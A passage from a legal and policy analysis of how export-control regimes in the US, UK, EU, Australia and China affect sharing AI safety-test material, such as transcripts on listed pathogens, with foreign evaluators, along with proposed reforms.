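The regulation's rules on technical assistance come closest to the American rules on deemed exports. They cover instruction, advice and the passing on of "working knowledge or skills", including by word of mouth. They apply to help that someone in the EU gives to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. They therefore cover help given to a Brazilian professor visiting Berlin for a week, but not to the Brazilian employee who has settled there.

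Even the professor's visit seldom requires a licence. The evaluator needs one only if the authorities have told her that the items may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If she knows of such a use, she must tell the authorities, who then decide whether she needs a licence. The rule exempts technical assistance to residents of nine partner countries and territories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and assistance that a member state's own agencies provide in their official tasks. A national AI institute could rely on the second exemption when it advises a visitor, but not when it emails listed technology abroad, because the exemption covers only technical assistance.

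The exclusions for public information and basic scientific research apply to both exports and technical assistance. The 2021 regulation kept the definition of basic research that the Dutch court had interpreted narrowly, so European evaluators have little reason to expect a broader interpretation.

### The EU code of practice

European AI law calls for developers to produce and share material that export law may restrict. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply.

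The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess CBRN risks. It also expects them to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases, and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers. Evaluators need enough access and information to evaluate the models properly.

No provision of the code specifically covers export-controlled content. The closest one lets a developer redact its report to the AI Office if national security laws that bind the developer require it. The code does not define those laws, but the EAR and the ITAR probably qualify because Congress passed the statutes behind them partly to protect national security. A developer would be wise to agree on this with the AI Office before relying on the clause.

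An American developer would seldom have to redact know-how about a natural pathogen from its report to the AI Office, since all 27 EU countries belong to the Australia Group. A passage about a militarised agent would need DDTC's permission, and until that arrived the report would have a gap in the part that deals with the most dangerous answers.

The code is less clear about outside evaluators. It excuses a signatory from using one if a proper search finds nobody suitably qualified. It does not address a qualified evaluator whom the developer may not lawfully brief. The developer could argue that this person is unavailable, but the AI Office could fairly reply that the developer should have applied for a licence or looked for another expert.

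### Australia

Australia has come closest to copying the American deemed export rule. Its Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 already required a permit to send listed technology abroad. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply such technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The new rules began in September 2024, and the offences took effect in March 2025. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

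The same Act created offences for passing some Australian goods and technology from one foreign country to another, and for providing certain services related to military items to foreign persons abroad. A partner who forwards the transcript to a third country may therefore need Australian permission, as with a reexport under American law.

An evaluator in Sydney needs a permit to show the transcript to a Brazilian colleague, unless an exception applies. The most useful exception covers citizens and permanent residents of 25 countries on an official list, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and much of the EU. It would cover a Canadian colleague but not an Indian one, because the 2024 list omits India, although India belongs to the Australia Group. Australian permanent residents are not foreign persons, so sharing with them requires no exception.

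The list may also help people with more than one nationality. As it is worded, a colleague who is both Iranian and British qualifies through his British citizenship, though he would still count as Iranian under the ITAR.

Another exception covers foreign persons who hold a recognised security clearance, and it would help a government institute more than a start-up. The exception for fundamental research resembles the American one, so a university team that agrees to keep dangerous answers secret would probably not qualify for it.

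The email to the American institute would also need a permit by default. Australia has lifted this requirement for many supplies to the United States and the United Kingdom under AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership, but it keeps a list of exclusions that the evaluator would have to check for biological technology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 separately forbids supplying goods or services that may assist a weapons programme, and no AUKUS exception would protect a supplier who knew of such a programme.

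### China's existing controls

China is not a member of the Australia Group but has had its own controls on dual-use biological agents and related technology since 2002. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers technical documents and other data connected with a controlled item, so it can apply to a transcript. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) implements the law for items with both civilian and military uses.

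The 2020 law covers transfers out of China. It also covers Chinese citizens or organisations providing controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals, wherever they are. On that wording, an evaluator at a Chinese company in Beijing needs a licence to show her Brazilian colleague know-how for a pathogen on China's list. She also needs one to email the transcript to the American institute. The clause on foreign recipients works like the American rule, except that it also depends on who provides the information.

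Alongside this system, China has the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to CSET, technologies in the prohibited part of the catalogue may not leave China under any circumstances, and a much longer list is subject to unspecified restrictions. 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the ministries' July notice, places catalogue technologies with military uses under export control administration.

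### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue and, in the same document, ordered exporters to register before exporting any of them (Ministry of Commerce [商务部], 2026). The proposed entries were open for comment until 15 November and are not yet binding, but the registration duty applied from the day of the announcement. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found no final catalogue on the commerce ministry's pages on 28 October.

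Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, including pathogens. According to 谢 and 黄's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a ministry spokesperson said that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. In 东方财富网's *商务部、科技部拟新增五项生物医药技术出口管制* (2026), the spokesperson explained that the pathogen technology would be prohibited because it directly concerns human health and national biosecurity.

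If the transcript's know-how fell under the final pathogen entry, no licence could make the email to America lawful. The ministries have proposed easier licensing for joint research and public health emergencies, but only for restricted technologies. An industry analyst quoted in *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规，跨境交易安全边界如何定？* (邹, 2026) expects that research institutions will have to rearrange what they share in international projects. The analyst thinks the pathogen entry is meant to stop high-risk technology from spreading, while the other biomedical entries mostly protect Chinese industry.

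### Are test data and methods covered?

The text of Announcement No. 48 does not mention capability evaluations, test questions, transcripts or testing methods. The announcement could cover them only if their content fits one of the technical entries in the annex.

The entry Token Runner describes would restrict a large model if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A test score can therefore help bring a model under export controls, but that does not make the score itself a controlled technology.

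A transcript is also hard to describe as the technology of a large model. According to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. A model's answer is arguably such a product, though the spokesperson did not discuss that case.

Cybersecurity tests are a harder case. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A test score alone reveals neither technology. But the program that runs the test may contain a working method for finding vulnerabilities, so a Chinese evaluator who sent it abroad would face a greater legal risk than one who sent the results.

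In the pathogen example, the transcript's origin in an AI test makes no obvious difference. The evaluator would compare the know-how with the pathogen entry, as she would if it came from a laboratory notebook. The announcement exempts AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, but does not repeat that exemption in its passage on biomedicine.

### Who has to register in China?

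An exporter has to register if it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for instance by assigning a patent
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- owns or controls the technology and passes into foreign hands
- receives a notice from the ministry requiring registration in some other situation

Showing the transcript to the Brazilian in Beijing is not one of the first three. Emailing it to the American institute does not transfer ownership, so the evaluator might not have to register for that either, if the institute only reads it. If a contract lets the institute use the know-how in its own work, the licensing condition fits more closely. These conditions suit patent deals and company sales better than a test report.

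To register, which is different from getting a licence, the exporter states who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October. According to Token Runner, the Chinese AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange a week later that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

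Until the catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires only registration, even for technologies on the prohibited list. The evaluator still needs a licence for the pathogen know-how if the older dual-use controls cover it.

### Foreign testers and Chinese models

China has taken a clearer position than the United States on foreign access to models. According to 谢 and 黄, the ministry's spokesperson said the question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Answering foreign users through a programming interface, a website or an app does not count as exporting the model, even if it is on the restricted list. Installing the model on a customer's computers abroad does count, though deploying it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad may qualify for automatic licensing.

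A British institute could therefore test a restricted Chinese model over the internet without bringing the developer under the model export rules. If the institute wanted to run the model on its own secure machines, the developer would need permission. Critics of the June order against Anthropic wanted Commerce to make roughly this distinction. But the exemption applies to the model, and the spokesperson did not say that it also covers answers containing controlled pathogen know-how.

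### Joint testing by government institutes

Government AI institutes began testing models together in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

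Kenya and Singapore are outside the Australia Group. If the American member wanted to share know-how for a listed pathogen with the whole network, it would need a licence or an exception for those two countries. The British and Australian members would face their own countries' rules on sending it abroad.

The network's early joint exercises avoided the problem. The first tested an openly available Meta model on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises compared safeguards across languages and tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Export law may have influenced the choice of subjects, but they also suit a first exercise among countries with different languages and levels of expertise.

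In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and biology was one of the subjects. The published biology results came from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, and the reports contain no weapons transcripts. The two governments could exchange such scores without a licence.

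No institute appears to have reported that export law stopped, delayed or narrowed a joint test. This is only weak evidence that the rules have had no effect, because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and officials who leave a dangerous subject out of a joint test have no reason to announce it.

### The two transfers under five legal systems

The table assumes that the transcript concerns an ordinary listed pathogen, that none of it is public and that nobody suspects a weapons use. The foreign partner is a British institute in the American case and an American institute in the others.

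| Law | Brazilian colleague in the same office | Partner institute abroad | Foreign tester using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence needed | No licence for most listed pathogens | Disputed. Commerce required a licence for two models in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No licence | General or individual licence needed | No specific rule, but a prompt or answer can contain controlled technology |
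| European Union | No licence | General or individual licence needed; usually none between member states | No specific rule, but a prompt or answer can contain controlled technology |
| Australia | Permit needed, but not for citizens or permanent residents of 25 listed countries | Permit needed, unless the AUKUS exception covers the technology | No specific rule, but an answer can contain controlled technology |
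| China | Licence needed on the wording of the 2020 law, if the pathogen is on China's list | Licence needed now if the pathogen is on China's list; the draft catalogue could prohibit the transfer | Outside the proposed controls on large models, though an answer may still be controlled |

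## Do the controls weaken safety testing, and what changes are proposed?

American law can require a licence for sharing test material within one office where British law would not. In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the American rules make safety tests worse and may even increase the risk of a biological attack. Set out as premises, their argument is:

1. Good tests need specialists, and many of the best are foreign nationals.
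2. Some of the material these specialists would handle requires a licence.
3. Licences take longer to get than developers allow for testing.
4. Developers respond by testing less or by using weaker teams.

If all four premises are true, rules meant to stop weapons know-how from spreading may let a model reach the public before anyone has discovered that it supplies such know-how. The regulations support the premise about licences, but the evidence for the other three is much weaker.

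### Do good tests need foreign specialists?

Bloomfield and colleagues say that many of the world's top biosecurity experts come from countries such as Canada, the United Kingdom and EU members. They give one example, the international study of DNA screening, but don't say how many foreign nationals work in American AI or biosecurity. No developer appears to have published the nationalities of its testers.

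OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute is better evidence that foreign specialists can find faults that matter, because the institute's reports led the company to change its safeguards. We don't know whether an American team would have missed those faults, because nobody seems to have given the same model to a mixed team and a team of US persons and compared the results. Many foreign-born scientists also hold green cards, so a developer can include them without a licence.

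Bloomfield and colleagues' case is also weaker because the countries they name all belong to the Australia Group. Nationals of those countries can receive know-how about most listed pathogens without an EAR licence, so the problem is mostly limited to militarised agents, ricin, saxitoxin, and specialists from countries outside the group. Nobody has published an estimate of how much test material or how many testers this affects.

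### Do licences take too long?

Bloomfield and colleagues claim that a first authorisation takes longer than an evaluation. This is plausible, but they cite no licensing statistics or test schedules to support it.

But a developer knows long before a model is ready that it will test for biological risks, so it can apply early. Both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. The delay then mainly affects the first application and requests to consult other specialists when a model does something unexpected, which may be when outside advice is most valuable.

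### Do developers test less as a result?

This premise has the least evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues write that companies face "enormous pressures" to limit tests to US persons or reduce their scope, but they don't document any test that a company cancelled, shortened or weakened for this reason. Their main evidence is OpenAI's 27 October 2025 letter to the White House.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request in the Federal Register for examples of federal rules that hold back AI. It asked respondents to identify the rules precisely and say which activities they were currently inhibiting or delaying. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied with an eleven-page letter, much of it about electricity and manufacturing. Export controls on safety testing take up one bullet point. Lehane complained of a "lengthy license approval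 process" but did not say how long it takes, name a delayed test or say whether OpenAI had ever applied for a license.

A company has an interest in listing rules it wants the government to relax. It also has reasons not to give examples, since doing so would mean admitting that it had tested a model badly or shared controlled information without permission. The letter is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted the rules changed, but weak evidence that the rules had harmed its tests.

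The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group that supports biological testing by outside evaluators, also replied to the request. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) wrote that the usual biological benchmarks may cost too much for small companies, and that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, cannot evaluate many models quickly. They did not mention export controls, but they were making two specific recommendations, about DNA screening and legal liability, so the omission does not show that the controls cause no trouble. Still, cost and government capacity may limit testing more than licences do.

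Developers may also keep their foreign testers and interpret the rules generously, which leaves the quality of their tests unchanged but carries some risk of a fine. Bloomfield and colleagues include this among the available choices.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic caused the clearest interruption, covering even the company's foreign employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The order shows how quickly export law can stop work on a model's safeguards. But Commerce was controlling access to the models themselves, so a new exemption for transcripts and reports would not have kept the foreign staff at work.

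Bloomfield and colleagues add that competitors in countries without such rules can move faster. That may be true of British or European developers, but it is less clearly true of Chinese ones, because China's 2020 law, as worded, also requires a licence to show controlled know-how to a foreign colleague. American developers compete mostly under the same rules, and the one that takes them least seriously may have the greatest advantage.

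### The case for keeping the controls

Test material can be as dangerous as the model that produced it. A public user who wants a method for making a toxin has to get past the safeguards and then guess whether the answer is right. Someone with a graded transcript from a safety team has to do neither. A person seeking weapons know-how would have good reason to apply for a testing job, especially one that gave access to an unrestricted model.

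In a licence application, the developer must tell the government who will receive the information, what they will use it for and how they will protect it. Without a licence requirement, the only check may be the company's own vetting, which is not always reliable, as the lapse on Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms showed. The government can punish a leak afterwards, but the recipient will still know the method.

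CSET notes that the EAR have for more than 30 years prohibited exports by people who know they are helping a weapons programme, and argues that these rules can address some of the threats from AI. If the government exempted everything that a company called safety testing, a weapons programme could try to obtain know-how by posing as a test contractor. Any exemption would therefore need a way to distinguish genuine test contractors from impostors.

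The burden may be modest for a well-organised developer, which can share most material with allied nationals without an EAR licence, obtain multi-year permission for its regular partners, and give everyone else scores or redacted transcripts. A small evaluation company with no export lawyer would find this harder, as would an academic who joins a test for a few days.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export law can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, the developer may be liable for an unlicensed export. This risk gives developers a reason to find out what their models will reveal and to improve the safeguards before release.

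The incentive to test is weakened because a test also creates a record of what the company knew. If a developer's own report shows that a model supplies controlled know-how, the developer would find it harder to claim an honest mistake after releasing the model anyway. A cynical company might therefore prefer not to test, although ignorance would not protect it from civil fines. The larger problem is that, without official guidance on model outputs, developers may doubt that either agency would ever bring such a case.

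### Could testing a model count as helping to build a weapon?

A team of only Americans avoids the deemed export rule but is still subject to section 744.6 of the EAR, which bans US persons from supporting weapons programmes. The exact wording of that ban determines whether it could cover good-faith testing.

No US person may "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide" without a BIS licence, according to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (text as of August 2026). Support includes shipping items for a weapons programme and performing any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one.

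Parts of this wording closely fit the work of professional testers. A salaried red-teamer works under employment, and a consultant works under a contract. The word "may" sets a low threshold, because a person needs to know only that her work could help, not that it will. Testers know that a dangerous answer could help an attacker, which is why they look for one.

A 2019 version of the wording on LegalFix was narrower, covering work that a person "knows will directly assist" in making or using such weapons. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, BIS expanded the prohibitions in March 2021 and specified what counts as support. Under the old text, a tester could have argued that her work did not assist anyone directly, but that argument is no longer enough by itself.

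She still has a strong defence, because the rule requires a weapons activity for her to assist, and in a genuine evaluation nobody is trying to make a weapon. The rule's examples of support include buying, storing, financing and transporting things, as well as negotiating "in furtherance of" a weapons activity, all of which are services to somebody else's project. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the 2021 rule on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act about US persons' activities "in connection with" weapons, which also suggests that Congress was thinking of real programmes.

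This rule concerns support for a weapons programme, and a person can possess a dangerous design without supporting such a programme. That answers the best reply, which is that the rule does not mention motive and that a complete, workable design produced by a model exists whatever the tester wanted it for.

The literal reading would also have absurd results. BIS must refuse a licence if the support would make "a material contribution" to a biological weapon, so the testers who drew out the most dangerous answers would be the least likely to get permission. Government testers would face the same rule, because the section's exception for federal employees' official duties covers support for foreign military-intelligence users but not for biological weapons. Hopkins notes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that the White House's 2025 plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier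 models for national security risks together with their developers. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, which can hardly treat work it has asked CAISI to do as illegal support for weapons.

Eliciting dangerous answers in good faith is therefore very unlikely to violate section 744.6. The risk would be greater if the tester later gave a working answer to someone she suspected of wanting a weapon, or kept helping a client whose questions no longer related to safety. If the State Department requires a licence for that help, for example because it is a defence service involving a militarised agent, the ITAR apply instead of section 744.6.

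A few sentences of official guidance could remove most of the doubt. An ordinary licence exception would not work, because section 744.6 allows none for its prohibition on supporting biological weapons. BIS would instead have to confirm that good-faith testing is not "support", or amend the section.

### The Brazilian virologist

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires a Brazilian virologist, who is in the country on a work visa, for two weeks to evaluate whether the model's answers about a listed virus would work. Some transcripts contain non-public production know-how, and a few describe a militarised form of the virus.

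At present the developer needs a BIS licence before showing her the production know-how and DDTC's permission before showing her the militarised material. The developer is unlikely to get either within two weeks unless an existing authorisation names her. Letting her question the unrestricted model would not solve the problem, since its answers could contain the same information.

She can still read the scores, work with harmless organisms and write questions from published papers. She can also write a grading guide from her own experience, because writing down what she already knows releases no information to her. An American biologist could then use the guide to mark the transcripts. This would use some of her expertise, but a guide cannot cover every odd answer, and she might notice a subtle mistake or an original idea that her American colleague would miss.

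The four main proposals would change her position in different ways:

| Proposal | What it would permit | Who could benefit | Safeguards | Effect on the virologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Exports and deemed exports for AI safety work without individual licences | "Vetted personnel" | Vetting, which OpenAI does not define | Could start on the first day if she passed the vetting |
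| Guidance and faster review | Nothing that now requires a licence, but clearer rules and quicker decisions | Any developer or evaluator | The existing licence review | Could start only if both agencies answered within days |
| Licence exception and ITAR exemption | Biosecurity tests and repairs without case-by-case licences | Approved organisations, possibly with staff from listed low-risk countries | Screening, security rules, records and audits | Could start on the first day if Brazil was on the list |
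| Controls on only the most dangerous information | Free sharing of less dangerous know-how | Everyone | Licences or restricted access for the rest | Depends on the virus |

### OpenAI's request for general authorisations

OpenAI asked BIS and DDTC either to grant general authorisations for safety work on CBRN risks and "other sensitive domains" or to confirm that developers do not need them. A general authorisation would help the virologist most. It would cover both kinds of transcript and could include the engineers who repair the safeguards.

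The EAR plainly require a licence for a Brazilian when the material is non-public know-how about a listed virus, so the agencies could not confirm that she needs none. They could confirm that bare scores and reports without hazardous content need no licence, but that material is already free to share. They would have to change the rules to exempt the rest.

Lehane's request is vague about safeguards. He does not say who would vet the testers, which nationalities would qualify or what records a company would keep. In the next bullet point, he asks the Justice Department to give companies immunity for testing models on child sexual abuse, and offers "strict containment" and test protocols cleared by the department or a similarly reputable body. The agencies could reasonably demand at least as much for weapons tests.

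OpenAI also asked only about exports and deemed exports. An authorisation in those terms would leave the doubt about section 744.6 in place.

### Guidance and faster decisions

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve American security, and to explain which licences suit such work. They also ask for expedited review with guaranteed response times and for a clear statement on section 744.6. The agencies could publish most of this without changing any regulation, so this is the easiest proposal to carry out.

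Faster review would help the virologist only if it was much quicker than DDTC's current target for close allies. Bloomfield and colleagues do not suggest a deadline, but for a two-week test the two agencies would have to decide in a few days, leaving little time to check her background. Developers could already try to get multi-year approval for a reserve list of specialists before they need them, and guidance showing them how might help her more than faster review.

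### An exception for approved organisations

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organisations could test models and repair safeguards with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. Possible conditions include security rules for biological information, staff screening, regular audits and records that officials could inspect.

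Another suggested condition is that the foreign specialists come from "specified low-risk jurisdictions". If the agencies used the Australia Group's membership as their list, the EAR exception would add little except for ricin and saxitoxin, though the ITAR exemption would be a large change for British and Canadian testers. But that list would exclude the Brazilian virologist, who needs an exception under both sets of rules. Vetting her individually would address the security concern more directly than judging her by nationality, though it would take time unless someone had already vetted her.

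The government would also need a way to approve organisations. Hopkins and colleagues offer a possible model, although they designed it to limit developers' liability for harm, not for export control. Under their proposal, CAISI would write standards for biosecurity evaluations after public consultation, and an existing federal programme for accrediting laboratories would accredit the evaluators. Hopkins and colleagues warn that if private bodies compete to certify developers, companies will look for the most lenient one. The same could happen if companies chose who approved them for an export exemption.

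### Controls on only the most dangerous information

The government could instead control less information and protect it better. Hopkins argues that CAISI should put pandemic-level risks first, because testing for every biological harm is neither possible nor practical. She also recommends controlled access to model outputs that increase pandemic risks. She does not propose changing the export lists, but a narrower export control could follow the same principle.

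The virologist could probably read the production know-how immediately if she was working on a listed virus that spreads poorly between people. With a likely pandemic virus, the transcripts on which her advice mattered most would stay restricted. The militarised material would presumably also stay under the ITAR.

A narrower control would also clash with existing policy. Ricin cannot cause a pandemic, yet the EAR control it more strictly than most pathogens that might cause one. The United States would also have to persuade the other Australia Group members to narrow their common lists, or depart from those lists on its own. One advantage of the change is that a rule based on what an agent can do could cover a new pathogen that is not on any list.

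The most useful change for the virologist's two-week test would be an exception for approved organisations, based on vetting each specialist rather than on nationality alone. It would keep more safeguards than OpenAI's request and would not require the government to decide in advance which pathogens matter. BIS would still have to issue separate guidance on section 744.6.

### What has the government done?

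As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS, DDTC, the White House or Congress had granted any of these requests. Licence applications are generally confidential, so the agencies may have given individual companies licences or advice without public notice.

OSTP received 793 comments through the process OpenAI used. It had announced that it would not respond to individual submissions, so the lack of a public answer to OpenAI is not a refusal. The request for comments came from the AI Action Plan, under which the office was to work with other agencies on "appropriate action", but no action on export controls for safety testing is publicly known.

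The executive order of 2 June 2026 did not fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as assigning the Treasury and other departments tasks to secure the deployment of frontier models. The order disclaims any authority to require licences for new models, but WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that this disclaimer "does not speak to export controls". Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the order.

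Swift reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the restrictions on Anthropic were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Public standards might eventually include rules for foreign testers. But Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had still not released its AI framework. It was unclear whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that could make work with the British institute harder.

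The summary of the November chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no relief for safety testing. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, from one of its licence requirements because BIS considers them less of a threat. Since BIS is willing to make exceptions for particular uses of AI, it could presumably make one for testing. However, the Commerce Department may be reluctant. Powers (2026) observed in *Mind the Gap* in November that the department was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

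DDTC has taken no known steps for AI testers either. The State Department's October proposal to review the Munitions List and its planned general licence for close partners both concern defence trade, and neither appears to mention capability evaluations.

In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire outside auditors. CAISI would license the auditors, and developers would have to give them sufficient access to company materials, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The summary lists no export exemption for auditors with foreign staff. The draft also provides for a Government Accountability Office report on federal rules that affect AI innovation, which could cover export controls.

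In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) came closer to addressing the problem. It would protect companies that share information in good faith about AI security risks, including the risk that a model could help someone build a CBRN weapon, but only from antitrust law. Two American developers could share information about a dangerous jailbreak without fear of an antitrust suit, but could still need an export licence before a Brazilian employee could read the controlled parts of that information.
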